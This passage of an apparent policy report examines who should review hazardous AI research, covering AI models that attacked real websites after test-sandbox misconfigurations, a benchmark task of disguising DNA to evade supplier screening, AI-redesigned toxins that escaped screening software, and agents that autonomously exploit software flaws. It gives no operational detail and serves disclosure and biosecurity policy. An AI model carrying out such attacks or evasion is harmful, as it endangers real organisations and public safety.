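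Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's models escaped from a different test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and two of the affected organisations said they had not noticed the activity. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor seems to have noticed it for about three months.

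In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case. Irregular had set OpenAI's models a capture-the-flag exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and operated it using login details it had found. Meta confirmed an incident at about the same time, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* later reported one involving Google.

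The labs mostly blame the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its three incidents to a misconfiguration in the third party's environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted much of this. He told a Bloomberg event that the isolation controls were not in place as intended because of human error and a misunderstanding, and also cited time pressure. He said the models had not defeated the controls.

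Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the error went unnoticed. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests involving at least thousands of simulations. Its staff usually check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but in this case they missed a little-known domain. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software was little help, because in a hacking test nearly everything the model does looks like an attack.

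Irregular's explanation also shows that when labs share a contractor, a fault in its work can affect all of them. Irregular traces the disclosures to one issue, which came from a single test scenario used with several customers. Competing labs that had built their own tests would have been unlikely to make the same mistake in the same months. A gap in a shared contractor's judgment about papers could also affect every lab that relies on it.

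Outsiders took some time to learn how far the problem extended. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether it had other affected clients. Irregular later wrote that it had timed its account to follow its customers' statements. Security experts criticised that account for leaving key questions open, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account did not give the total number of incidents. A contractor that owes confidentiality to several clients may be slow to warn the public, or to tell one client about a problem it found while working for another.

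Irregular says it has since added safeguards, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on internet access, monitoring, handling login details and when to stop a test. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular, according to Globes.

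These incidents happened during tests of models, and a reviewer who only reads a manuscript cannot cause one. But if a paper describes a system that finds and exploits software flaws, a careful reviewer may want to run it, preferably on a network with no route to the internet. The lab and the reviewer should agree on that arrangement in writing beforehand, and someone who didn't build the test network should check that it is isolated. For many papers, the text, code and existing test results will be enough, and the lab then has no reason to take the extra risk of letting a reviewer run the system.

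### Evaluators who publish their own papers

Evaluation organisations also produce research that could help an attacker, and must decide what to leave out. One example is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and Active Site, another organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It presents three tests of whether AI agents can do practical molecular biology, and major AI companies already use them to test models before release.

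In one test, an agent must design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, and in another it must program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. In the third and most sensitive, Screening Evasion, it must disguise a sequence so that DNA suppliers' checks on customer orders do not detect it. The researchers tested eight models and compared them with biologists who could also program. On each task, every model they could score did better than the median expert, although some models refused Screening Evasion entirely.

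The authors acknowledge in their impact statement that publishing such a result carries an attention hazard. They left out the prompt for Screening Evasion, and they argue that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh the remaining risk. They had good reason to withhold this prompt in particular, because they had worded it to hide the purpose of the task. Several models detected its purpose anyway, but others complied, and anyone who had the wording could have tried it on those models.

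Another part of their justification is weaker. The impact statement says that the tests measure capabilities "already documented in public literature", but the results section says that Screening Evasion, the paper's most dangerous task, has no published protocol and that the literature does not describe methods for this kind of disguise. The authors may have meant that the general weakness was already public, which would be consistent with both passages. But whether a hazard is already public is one of the main things a reviewer has to establish, and the two passages give different answers for this task.

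An outside reader weighing the publication decision might have asked the authors to resolve this. The paper thanks nine people, all from SecureBio, for discussions and feedback on the manuscript. They may well have discussed the hazards carefully, and the decision to withhold the prompt suggests that someone did. But they were colleagues of most of the authors, so SecureBio was in much the same position as a lab whose own staff review its papers.

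A second opinion would be easy to get in a case like this. SecureBio could ask a biosecurity specialist at another organisation to review only the sensitive passages of a draft, and it could do the same for others in return. The specialist would not need to repeat the experiments or see any lab's unreleased model. For *ABC-Bench*, the specialist would have read a few pages about one task and the prompt that the authors planned to withhold.

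## Academic and non-profit biosecurity consultants

Many people who study the misuse of biology work at universities or non-profit organisations, and AI labs can ask them for a second opinion on particular papers and models. Some of these consultants review a draft without joining the project. Others join and become coauthors, which gives them more say over the text but makes the paper partly their own work.

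The most detailed public account of such advice is about a Microsoft paper on a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. The team fixed the weakness within months but took much longer to decide what it could safely publish.

### The weakness Microsoft found

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case to show the participants. He recalls in a Microsoft podcast that he asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it kept its shape, and perhaps its effect, but the software that checks DNA orders would no longer detect it.

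Scientists who design a protein on a computer normally need to buy the DNA that encodes it before they can make it. Suppliers check the customer's identity and compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous sequences. James Diggans, who set up the biosecurity programme at the supplier Twist Bioscience, explains in the podcast that this comparison relies on similarity to natural sequences. AI design tools weaken the link between how a protein's sequence looks and what the protein does. The team called its work the Paraphrase Project because a sentence can keep its meaning when its words change.

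Horvitz and Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of rewritten sequences of the toxin ricin. They asked Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the sequences through their screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the software did not detect them. Nobody made the proteins, so it was not known whether any would have been poisonous.

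### Ten months of confidential work

A small group at the workshop recognised the result as a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that defenders don't know about yet. Horvitz and Wittmann shared their findings with a few trusted contacts, some in government. Horvitz also asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such flaws. The project then adopted the methods of a computer emergency response team, a group that organises the repair of a flaw before the public hears about it. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team and its partners worked confidentially for ten months.

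The team had to choose its advisers before it knew how dangerous its findings were. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which develops screening software, asked, "Who can we safely tell?" The team reasoned that it could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they would learn little from the findings and could help fix the problem. A lab could choose reviewers for other sensitive papers the same way, starting with specialists who already know most of what the draft contains.

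Twelve people from eight organisations eventually co-authored the paper. One came from the University of Birmingham and another, Tessa Alexanian, from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The rest worked for Microsoft, the two DNA suppliers and organisations that develop screening tools, so they could test and repair the tools themselves. An outside reviewer with only a manuscript could not have done this.

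Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. A fix made for one toxin might fail on others, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The team used computer predictions to estimate which rewritten versions were most likely to work, and checked how many of those the tools caught before and after the fixes.

In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. Horvitz writes that the team delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the repairs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released a first version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. The journal Science published the final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid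 biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025. It reports that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The repairs greatly improved detection of the versions more likely to behave like the original proteins.

This is coordinated disclosure applied to a biology paper, and it worked because the weakness was in software that its owners could change.

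### The argument over what to publish

Wittmann says the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and received contradictory advice. Alexanian recalls that some people would never share information about a potential biological catastrophe, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. Both groups believed their approach would make the public safer.

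The authors submitted the paper to Science with some sensitive details left out and explained why. The journal's peer reviewers asked for some of those details anyway. The request was understandable, because a reader cannot fully check a claim that software missed certain sequences without seeing the sequences. But some biosecurity advisers wanted the paper to include less.

For each item in the material, the authors asked what someone might do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk, given that a capable person could already assemble the open tools. Alexanian says this comparison let them publish more of the work, and the Science paper restored a lot of information missing from the first version.

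She also describes how openness can help persuade readers, a benefit that a reviewer could easily overlook. In January 2025 she spoke to people who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design. They found the project's argument much more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, which often contained little data. If authors cut too much from a paper like this, the people who need to act on it may not believe it.

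### Tiered access at IBBIS

Anyone can read the general findings, but only vetted applicants can get the more sensitive material, which IBBIS holds and the authors sorted into three tiers. The first tier contains the rewritten protein sequences, the second adds a record of which sequences the screening tools caught, and the third contains the code. Alexanian thinks each tier could make a malicious person's work easier, the code most of all, though she does not claim that releasing any of it would lead to widespread misuse.

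Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. IBBIS based the process on the checks DNA suppliers already make on their customers. Alexanian says the aim is to define what would disqualify an applicant and otherwise give most people access. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply.

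The arrangement also allows IBBIS to publish material once the risk subsides, and to pass its role to another trusted organisation if it has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running.

A committee of this kind has an easier task than someone who reviews a paper for open publication, because it can consider one applicant at a time and ask for more information, while the reviewer has to consider everyone who might ever read the paper. The committee can also tighten its rules later, although it cannot recover material it has already sent out. The main weakness is that an affiliation is poor evidence of good intentions and is easier for some honest scientists to show than for others. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules.

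Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for managing an information hazard. The same team has since used tiered access for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), and researchers have to apply to IBBIS for the supplementary data. The team tested whether the repaired software could still recognise redesigned proteins when an order contained only short pieces of them. Two of the four tools did this well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved.

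Other authors may be able to move faster than Microsoft did. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium that maintains a shared definition of the sequences that screening tools should catch. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements for disclosing new weaknesses and is setting up a permanent working group. Its members have already responded together to at least one other potential weakness. An AI lab that found a similar flaw could now approach the consortium, but would still have to decide what to publish.

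Speed matters because AI research goes out of date quickly. Diggans said in the podcast that the design tools in the study were already two years old, and that he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months. Few machine-learning researchers would accept an 18-month delay, and a lab that expected one might be tempted not to consult anyone.

### Advice on three biological models

Developers of biological AI models have also sought outside advice, although their consultants mainly assessed models rather than manuscripts. These cases are still relevant to papers released with model weights.

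EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, makes models that learn patterns in protein sequences and can predict or design proteins. Nick Sofroniew of the company described its review process to the National Academies workshop. Staff first test a model on a fixed set of tasks relevant to risk, including tasks that involve viral proteins. They also estimate how much a precaution, such as leaving certain data out of training, would reduce the danger. Outside experts then assess the model against set criteria:

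- Does it make harm more likely?
- Does it lower the barriers to misuse?
- Do the scientific and public-health benefits of release outweigh the risks?

If the model needs restrictions, the company chooses from a list it has already drawn up. It can offer the model only through an online service, filter some sequences, give access only to vetted partners, or release the model in stages.

EvolutionaryScale excluded millions of viral sequences from ESM3's training data and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. The model remained useful overall but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting the fitness of viruses. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less useful to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. He called the decision cautious and said the company would keep considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

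The Arc Institute made a similar choice for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) explains that the developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and checked that the model would not give productive answers to queries about those pathogens. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, and members of her lab helped with responsible development. She was also a coauthor, so she advised the developers while they could still make changes, but she was not an independent reviewer of the finished work.

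After removing those data, the developers made everything else public. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the paper in Nature, announces the release of the model's parameters, code and training data. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards of this kind. Later work has questioned how well the protection from removing such data lasts once a model is public.

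Google DeepMind consulted more widely for AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. When it announced the model in May 2024, the company said it had consulted more than 50 domain experts, as well as specialist organisations, across biosecurity, research and industry. It first offered the model through a free website for non-commercial research. That November it released the code and let academics request the weights. A large panel can cover more of biology than one Stanford lab, but readers cannot tell from the number of experts how far they agreed or which suggestions changed the release.

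Removing data weakens a model for every user, including those with good reasons to use it. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, told the National Academies workshop that she favoured keeping low-risk tools open and placing stricter conditions on riskier ones. NTI has since proposed a similar framework, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses. Yassif warned that independent academics and small start-ups could not afford such systems, so she wants governments to help.

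### Why the experts disagree

Diggans told the National Academies workshop that opinions among the Paraphrase reviewers ranged widely and matched each person's tolerance for risk. The least tolerant tended to have outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Under that rule, adding another expert can only reduce what is published, and one very cautious reviewer can almost have a veto.

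Evidence seldom settles these disagreements because, as Diggans told the workshop, researchers cannot make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to find out whether they are excellent weapons. Biosecurity reviewers who overrate a protein's danger may never learn of the mistake, whereas security researchers usually find out that they have overrated a software flaw when the attack fails. Years of experience may therefore make biosecurity reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

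Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in vocabulary. Diggans said the field needed shared terms and categories for information hazards so that people "don't talk past each other". Twist had started with a standard framework for rating software vulnerabilities, which helped but did not fully capture the risks of computational biology.

EvolutionaryScale had a much easier time with its outside reviewers, who Sofroniew said reached agreement fairly readily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. This request is easy to make and probably helps. A reviewer who has to name the harmful act, the person who could carry it out and the part of the paper that would help them is less able to object out of general unease.

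But the instruction may not explain all of the difference, because the two panels faced different questions. The Paraphrase reviewers assessed a demonstrated way past a safeguard, while EvolutionaryScale's reviewers assessed a model whose makers were willing to exclude the most worrying data. Agreement also doesn't prove that a panel is right, because reviewers who consider only immediate risks might approve a method that becomes dangerous when better tools arrive. A lab could ask reviewers about present risks first, then ask which expected advances would change their answer.

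Other speakers at the workshop disagreed about where the burden of proof should lie. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted researchers to share their work by default and control access only for very specific reasons. He added that if the likely harm was great enough, researchers might do better not to start the work, and that they should consider this long before publication. An unnamed participant accepted openness as the default except where research could substantially raise the risk of a pandemic. If a model had an estimated 50% chance of a very dangerous outcome, this participant would stop the work rather than test the estimate in a laboratory.

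Two reviewers can agree that a paper has a tiny chance of contributing to a pandemic and still disagree about whether to publish it. More biological expertise cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. The lab could separate this question from the factual one by asking reviewers to estimate the likelihood and amount of damage before they make a recommendation. If the estimates differ, the reviewers can compare their evidence. If only the recommendations differ, the lab's leaders have to choose how cautious to be, and they should not present that choice as a technical finding.

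### Biologists who doubt that AI adds much danger

Some biologists think discussions of AI and biosecurity exaggerate what AI can do. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, describes the view that designing viruses is so difficult that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can achieve. On this view, even a government would need too much rare expertise for production to be feasible. The commentary, written by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, calls certain biologists, such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, too dismissive of the threat. It also acknowledges that both are AI experts with experience in synthetic virus design, so a lab could hardly dismiss their doubts as uninformed.

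The sceptics have good evidence. When researchers made the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those closely resembled an existing virus. The researchers also had to do a lot of laboratory work by hand. The author concludes that AI tools cannot invent entirely new viruses or remove the need for specialised supplies. The trial in which AI models failed to help novices in the laboratory also supports the sceptics, although the models it tested are now out of date.

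The Paraphrase Project later gave the sceptics some support. Wittmann and colleagues cite a follow-up laboratory study, done with harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that still work but differ enough from the originals to escape the repaired software. The experts who argued over the paper between 2023 and 2025 had to decide without this evidence for most of that time. Some of their caution may have been unnecessary, but they could not have known that, and the study measured only the danger that remained after the software was repaired.

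The commentary nevertheless expresses more worry than the sceptics do. AI has raised the share of designed proteins that work, so a small team can now make progress that would once have needed far more staff and money. Tens of thousands of people already have the hands-on skills to grow a virus. The commentary also argues that specialised biological models matter more for this kind of work than general chatbots do. If so, a lab with only a few hours of an outside biologist's time should spend them on papers that release a specialised model rather than papers that report a chatbot's test scores.

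The sceptical case is therefore strongest for novices and for wholly new organisms, and weaker for trained people who want to modify an existing one. A reviewer has to decide which of these a paper would help. A sceptic on the panel would help with that decision, and would also be useful because a panel that removes text until everyone is satisfied has no built-in way to notice when it has cut too much.

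For the detergent paper, a sceptic might ask whether anyone had ever used such a model to make a toxin more stable in a laboratory, not just on a computer. If nobody on the panel could name a case, the lab might still release the weights only to vetted applicants. But it would know that the restriction was based on a guess about future misuse, and it could set a date to review the evidence.

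## Security researchers and software owners as reviewers of cybersecurity papers

A program's owner often understands it better than anyone at an AI lab. So when an AI model finds a flaw in a program, a lab that tells the owner before publishing its paper gets an expert opinion without hiring anyone.

### From discovery to publication

AI labs have adapted coordinated disclosure to the flaws their models find. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software, because OpenAI expected such reporting to become necessary as AI systems improved. The usual disclosure steps are below, with time limits from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026.

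1. Confirm the flaw. Someone reproduces it, since a model may report a flaw that does not exist.
2. Rate its severity. Many researchers use a standard scale from 0 to 10, on which 9 or more is critical.
3. Tell the owner privately. Anthropic labels its reports as AI-generated findings and includes a suggested repair if it has one.
4. Wait for a fix or a deadline. The owner normally has 90 days, and Anthropic may allow 14 more if a fix is close. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a fix within seven days.
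5. Publish. After a fix comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

The last two steps are open to interpretation. Anthropic says it aims to share details after 90 days or when a fix appears, whichever comes first, but also that it will withhold full details for 45 days after a fix. The security company VulnCheck complained that the policy seemed to contradict itself and that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a summary first and the technical account later. A paper containing the technical account could then have to wait as long as 135 days.

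### What the owner knows and wants

The severity of a flaw depends partly on how people use the program, which the owner is well placed to know. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A model may correctly spot a programming error that no attacker could reach. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the foundation's projects assess AI findings themselves. They rank reports by urgency based on how people actually run the software, and the severity label is only one consideration. Anthropic likewise says it will generally accept the owner's view if the two disagree about severity.

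Owners also have reasons to delay publication. Some are good, because a rushed fix can break other things and users need time to install it. But a published flaw is embarrassing, and a company may prefer to repair it at its own pace. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft over a rigid 90-day policy, under which Google disclosed a vulnerability. A fixed deadline gives the owner time but limits how long it can delay publication. Anthropic also keeps its seven-day target when it has credible evidence of attacks, even if the owner considers the flaw minor.

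A software owner normally receives a report about one flaw rather than the whole paper. The owner can correct the description of the flaw and say when it would be safe to publish, but cannot judge whether the paper's account of how the model found the flaw reveals too much unless the lab also sends the relevant pages.

### One flaw or a general technique

Suppose a lab trains a model to find flaws in photo viewers, and its paper uses a flaw in one popular viewer as an example. The viewer's owner can fix that flaw, and after a few months the example will be mostly harmless. But the method may still find flaws in a hundred other viewers, and no single owner can fix them all.

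Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that people discussing AI research had borrowed conclusions from debates about software flaws. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but that this cannot be assumed for AI research. The photo paper includes both a software flaw, as its example, and AI research, as its method. The researchers might therefore follow coordinated disclosure faithfully for the flaw and never have anyone review the method.

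Anthropic's policy partly covers the middle ground. If a finding reflects a pattern that affects many projects, the company aims to notify those affected and help every maintainer respond before it publishes. (Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse.) This works when the affected projects are known, but they can't all be listed for a technique that improves with each new model. For the photo paper, the lab would also need a security researcher to read the manuscript and estimate how much time the method would save an attacker. A firm such as Irregular or an academic who works on automated flaw-finding might do this.

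### The prompts withheld in 2024

Daniel Kang, who later reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, was part of a research group that published several papers in 2024 on AI agents that attack software. The models in those papers are now old, but the papers are examples of research in which the attack technique matters more than any single software flaw.

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), the group tested its agents on isolated practice websites. The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publication and withheld the detailed steps because they thought the risks of releasing them outweighed the benefits. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 real flaws that were already public. Given the public description of each flaw, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of them within five attempts,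 though only 40% of its individual attempts worked. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7% within five attempts. The nine other models tested all failed.

The owners of the software could add little, because the flaws were already known. OpenAI did have something to learn, because its model had carried out the attacks. Fang and colleagues again informed OpenAI before publishing, and it asked them not to release their prompts. They agreed, but offered the prompts on request. OpenAI was in much the same position as a software owner. It knew the model and could change the model's responses to such requests, but it also had a commercial interest in how dangerous the model looked.

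It is hard to tell how much protection withholding the prompt gave. The agent took only 91 lines of code, and the paper names its tools and general framework, so a capable programmer could have built something similar. But the authors suspected that their prompt was the main reason their agent outperformed another research team's. If they were right, they withheld the most useful part of the work, which also made the result harder for other researchers to check.

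In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) showed that the agents' need for a description of each flaw was temporary. A team of GPT-4 agents, given no descriptions, exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts. OpenAI again asked for confidentiality, and this time the researchers withheld both code and prompts.

Less than a year later, the group was much more open. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) released a test built from 40 critical flaws, along with its data and code. They refer readers to an appendix for the prompts of the agents they tested, including the team design from 2024. In their impact statement, they justify the work on the grounds that the flaws, the attacks and the software were already public. Much the same was true of the 15 flaws in the earlier paper, and they do not explain in the statement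 why the group had become less cautious. They also thank the US government's AI safety institute for contributing to the test.

*CVE-Bench* reports its success rates inconsistently. The abstract gives a maximum of 13%, while the results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. By February 2026, a newer OpenAI model could solve most of the tasks it attempted on an early version of the test, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). The secret prompts of 2024 had probably lost most of their value by then, because attackers could gain more from a better model than from clever wording.

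### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the same day published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account of the model's hacking abilities. The paper's first author is Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who had left Google DeepMind. It reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training obtained complete working attacks by asking the model for them overnight.

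#### Who checked the findings

The model searched isolated copies of programs, and another instance of it filtered out trivial findings. Anthropic sent the most severe of the rest to professional security contractors, who checked each report by hand before it went to a maintainer. Across 198 reports, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%.

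This is useful evidence because OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), guidance from an open-source security foundation, lists inflated severity scores among the known faults of AI tools. The 89% is more informative than the 98% because Anthropic's public records use only four severity levels, from low to critical, and an error of one level could mean rating a medium flaw as high. The reports were also not a random sample, since Anthropic had selected severe findings for checking. The result would be weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own.

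The contractors judged whether flaws were real and how serious they were. Judging whether attackers would learn anything from Anthropic's publication is a different task, and the contractors' high rate of agreement has no bearing on it.

#### What Anthropic withheld

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published in April, so Carlini and colleagues left out the technical details of those flaws and often the names of the programs. They acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. For several flaws they printed a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can confirm that it produces the same code and so existed in April. Until then, readers can't tell whether the document contains what Anthropic says it does.

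Carlini and colleagues explain some fixed flaws at length, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The software's owners could tell Anthropic whether these flaws were safe to discuss. It is harder to judge whether a detailed explanation might help someone attack a different program. Carlini and colleagues write that the model mostly combined techniques that specialists already understand well, which suggests that experts would learn little from the explanations, though less experienced readers might learn more.

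The 2024 researchers had kept their prompts secret, whereas Anthropic published a summary of its prompt to Mythos Preview, essentially a simple request to look for a flaw, and restricted access to the model instead. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Project Glasswing names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners, so some of the biggest software owners could search their own products for flaws. According to Tech Brew, partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that partners could share important findings more widely.

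#### What happened to the reports

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws found by its Claude models, including Mythos Preview. On 2 November 2026 it gave these figures:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by six outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
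| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a direct measure of impact.

The checking has also become less thorough. In April the contractors were validating every report before it went out, and Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax this and would announce any change. By November more than three in five reports had gone to maintainers without the independent check, and the dashboard carries a warning that these may contain false positives. In some cases maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic has disclosed the change, but the April publication no longer describes how most reports reach software owners.

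### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Coordinated disclosure relies heavily on the owner's opinion and assumes that the owner has time to form one. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. curl stopped paying for reports early in 2026, after receiving many invented ones, but accurate reports then began arriving in large numbers, often from several people running the same tools.

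Other projects have had similar trouble. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its monthly security messages had risen from about nine to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). On 1 October, Google stopped taking new submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws (TechRadar, *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*).

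Unanswered reports undermine the software owner's role as a reviewer. If a maintainer doesn't respond for 90 days, the lab may assume there is no objection, when in fact nobody has read the report. A lab waiting to publish a paper has an interest in making that assumption.

Labs can do more of the work before they contact anyone. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* describes OpenAI's programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to reduce the burden on maintainers. Anthropic says it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending large numbers of reports. A research paper rarely needs hundreds of examples,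 so a lab could choose a few flaws, supply tested fixes and ask the maintainers about the passages it plans to print.

### Flaws with no reachable owner

Some software has no owner to consult because the company closed or the only volunteer moved on. If Anthropic hears nothing within 30 days, it aims to report the flaw to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps find the responsible people. If that fails too, Anthropic publishes when the deadline expires.

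According to the November figures, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. Some of those reports were probably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without replying, so the number of abandoned programs must be lower, though it could still be in the hundreds.

Publishing is harder to justify when no one will fix the flaw. A warning lets careful users remove the program or disconnect it from the internet, but other users may never see the warning, and attackers will learn that the flaw is permanent. A short warning that names the program but omits the technical details would give users most of what they need. The lab also can't consult the person best able to say how many people still run the software, so it has to ask another security researcher or leave that example out of the paper.

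### Who gains from publication

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders will benefit most in the end. They compare AI models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect the same of AI, but warn that attackers could gain more in the short term if labs release models carelessly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues considered it unclear which side would benefit more.

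Fuzzers helped defenders because people fixed the flaws the fuzzers found. Maintainers have so far fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. That share will rise, since many reports are recent and fixes take time, but the current figure shows how long software can stay vulnerable.

Secrecy during that period may also protect less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues observed that Mythos Preview could produce an attack from a flaw's public reference number and the published fix, a job that used to take a skilled person days or weeks. If attackers get models that good, the 45-day wait after a fix will do little to stop them, because the fix shows them where to look. In Elektroniktidningen's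 *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the widely used program HAProxy, considers secrecy pointless for flaws found by widely available tools, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day.

These arguments favour publishing individual flaws quickly, along with a fix, but they do not settle what to do with a paper about a better way of finding flaws. Defenders gain most from such a method if they can use it before attackers can, and Anthropic tried to arrange this by giving Glasswing partners the model first. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* records that Anthropic released a version with added safeguards in June, about two months later, although it soon suspended customer access because of US export controls. The partners' head start was shorter than the 90 days that Anthropic's own policy normally gives a software owner for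 a single flaw.

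## Government institutes, classified knowledge and security clearances

A university biologist can tell a lab whether a method is new to science, but usually doesn't know whether a hostile state has been stuck for years on the step it solves. Some government experts do know, because they read intelligence reports and the records of old weapons programmes. They are also the reviewers least free to explain their conclusions, because repeating what they know could be a crime.

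### What a government reviewer can add

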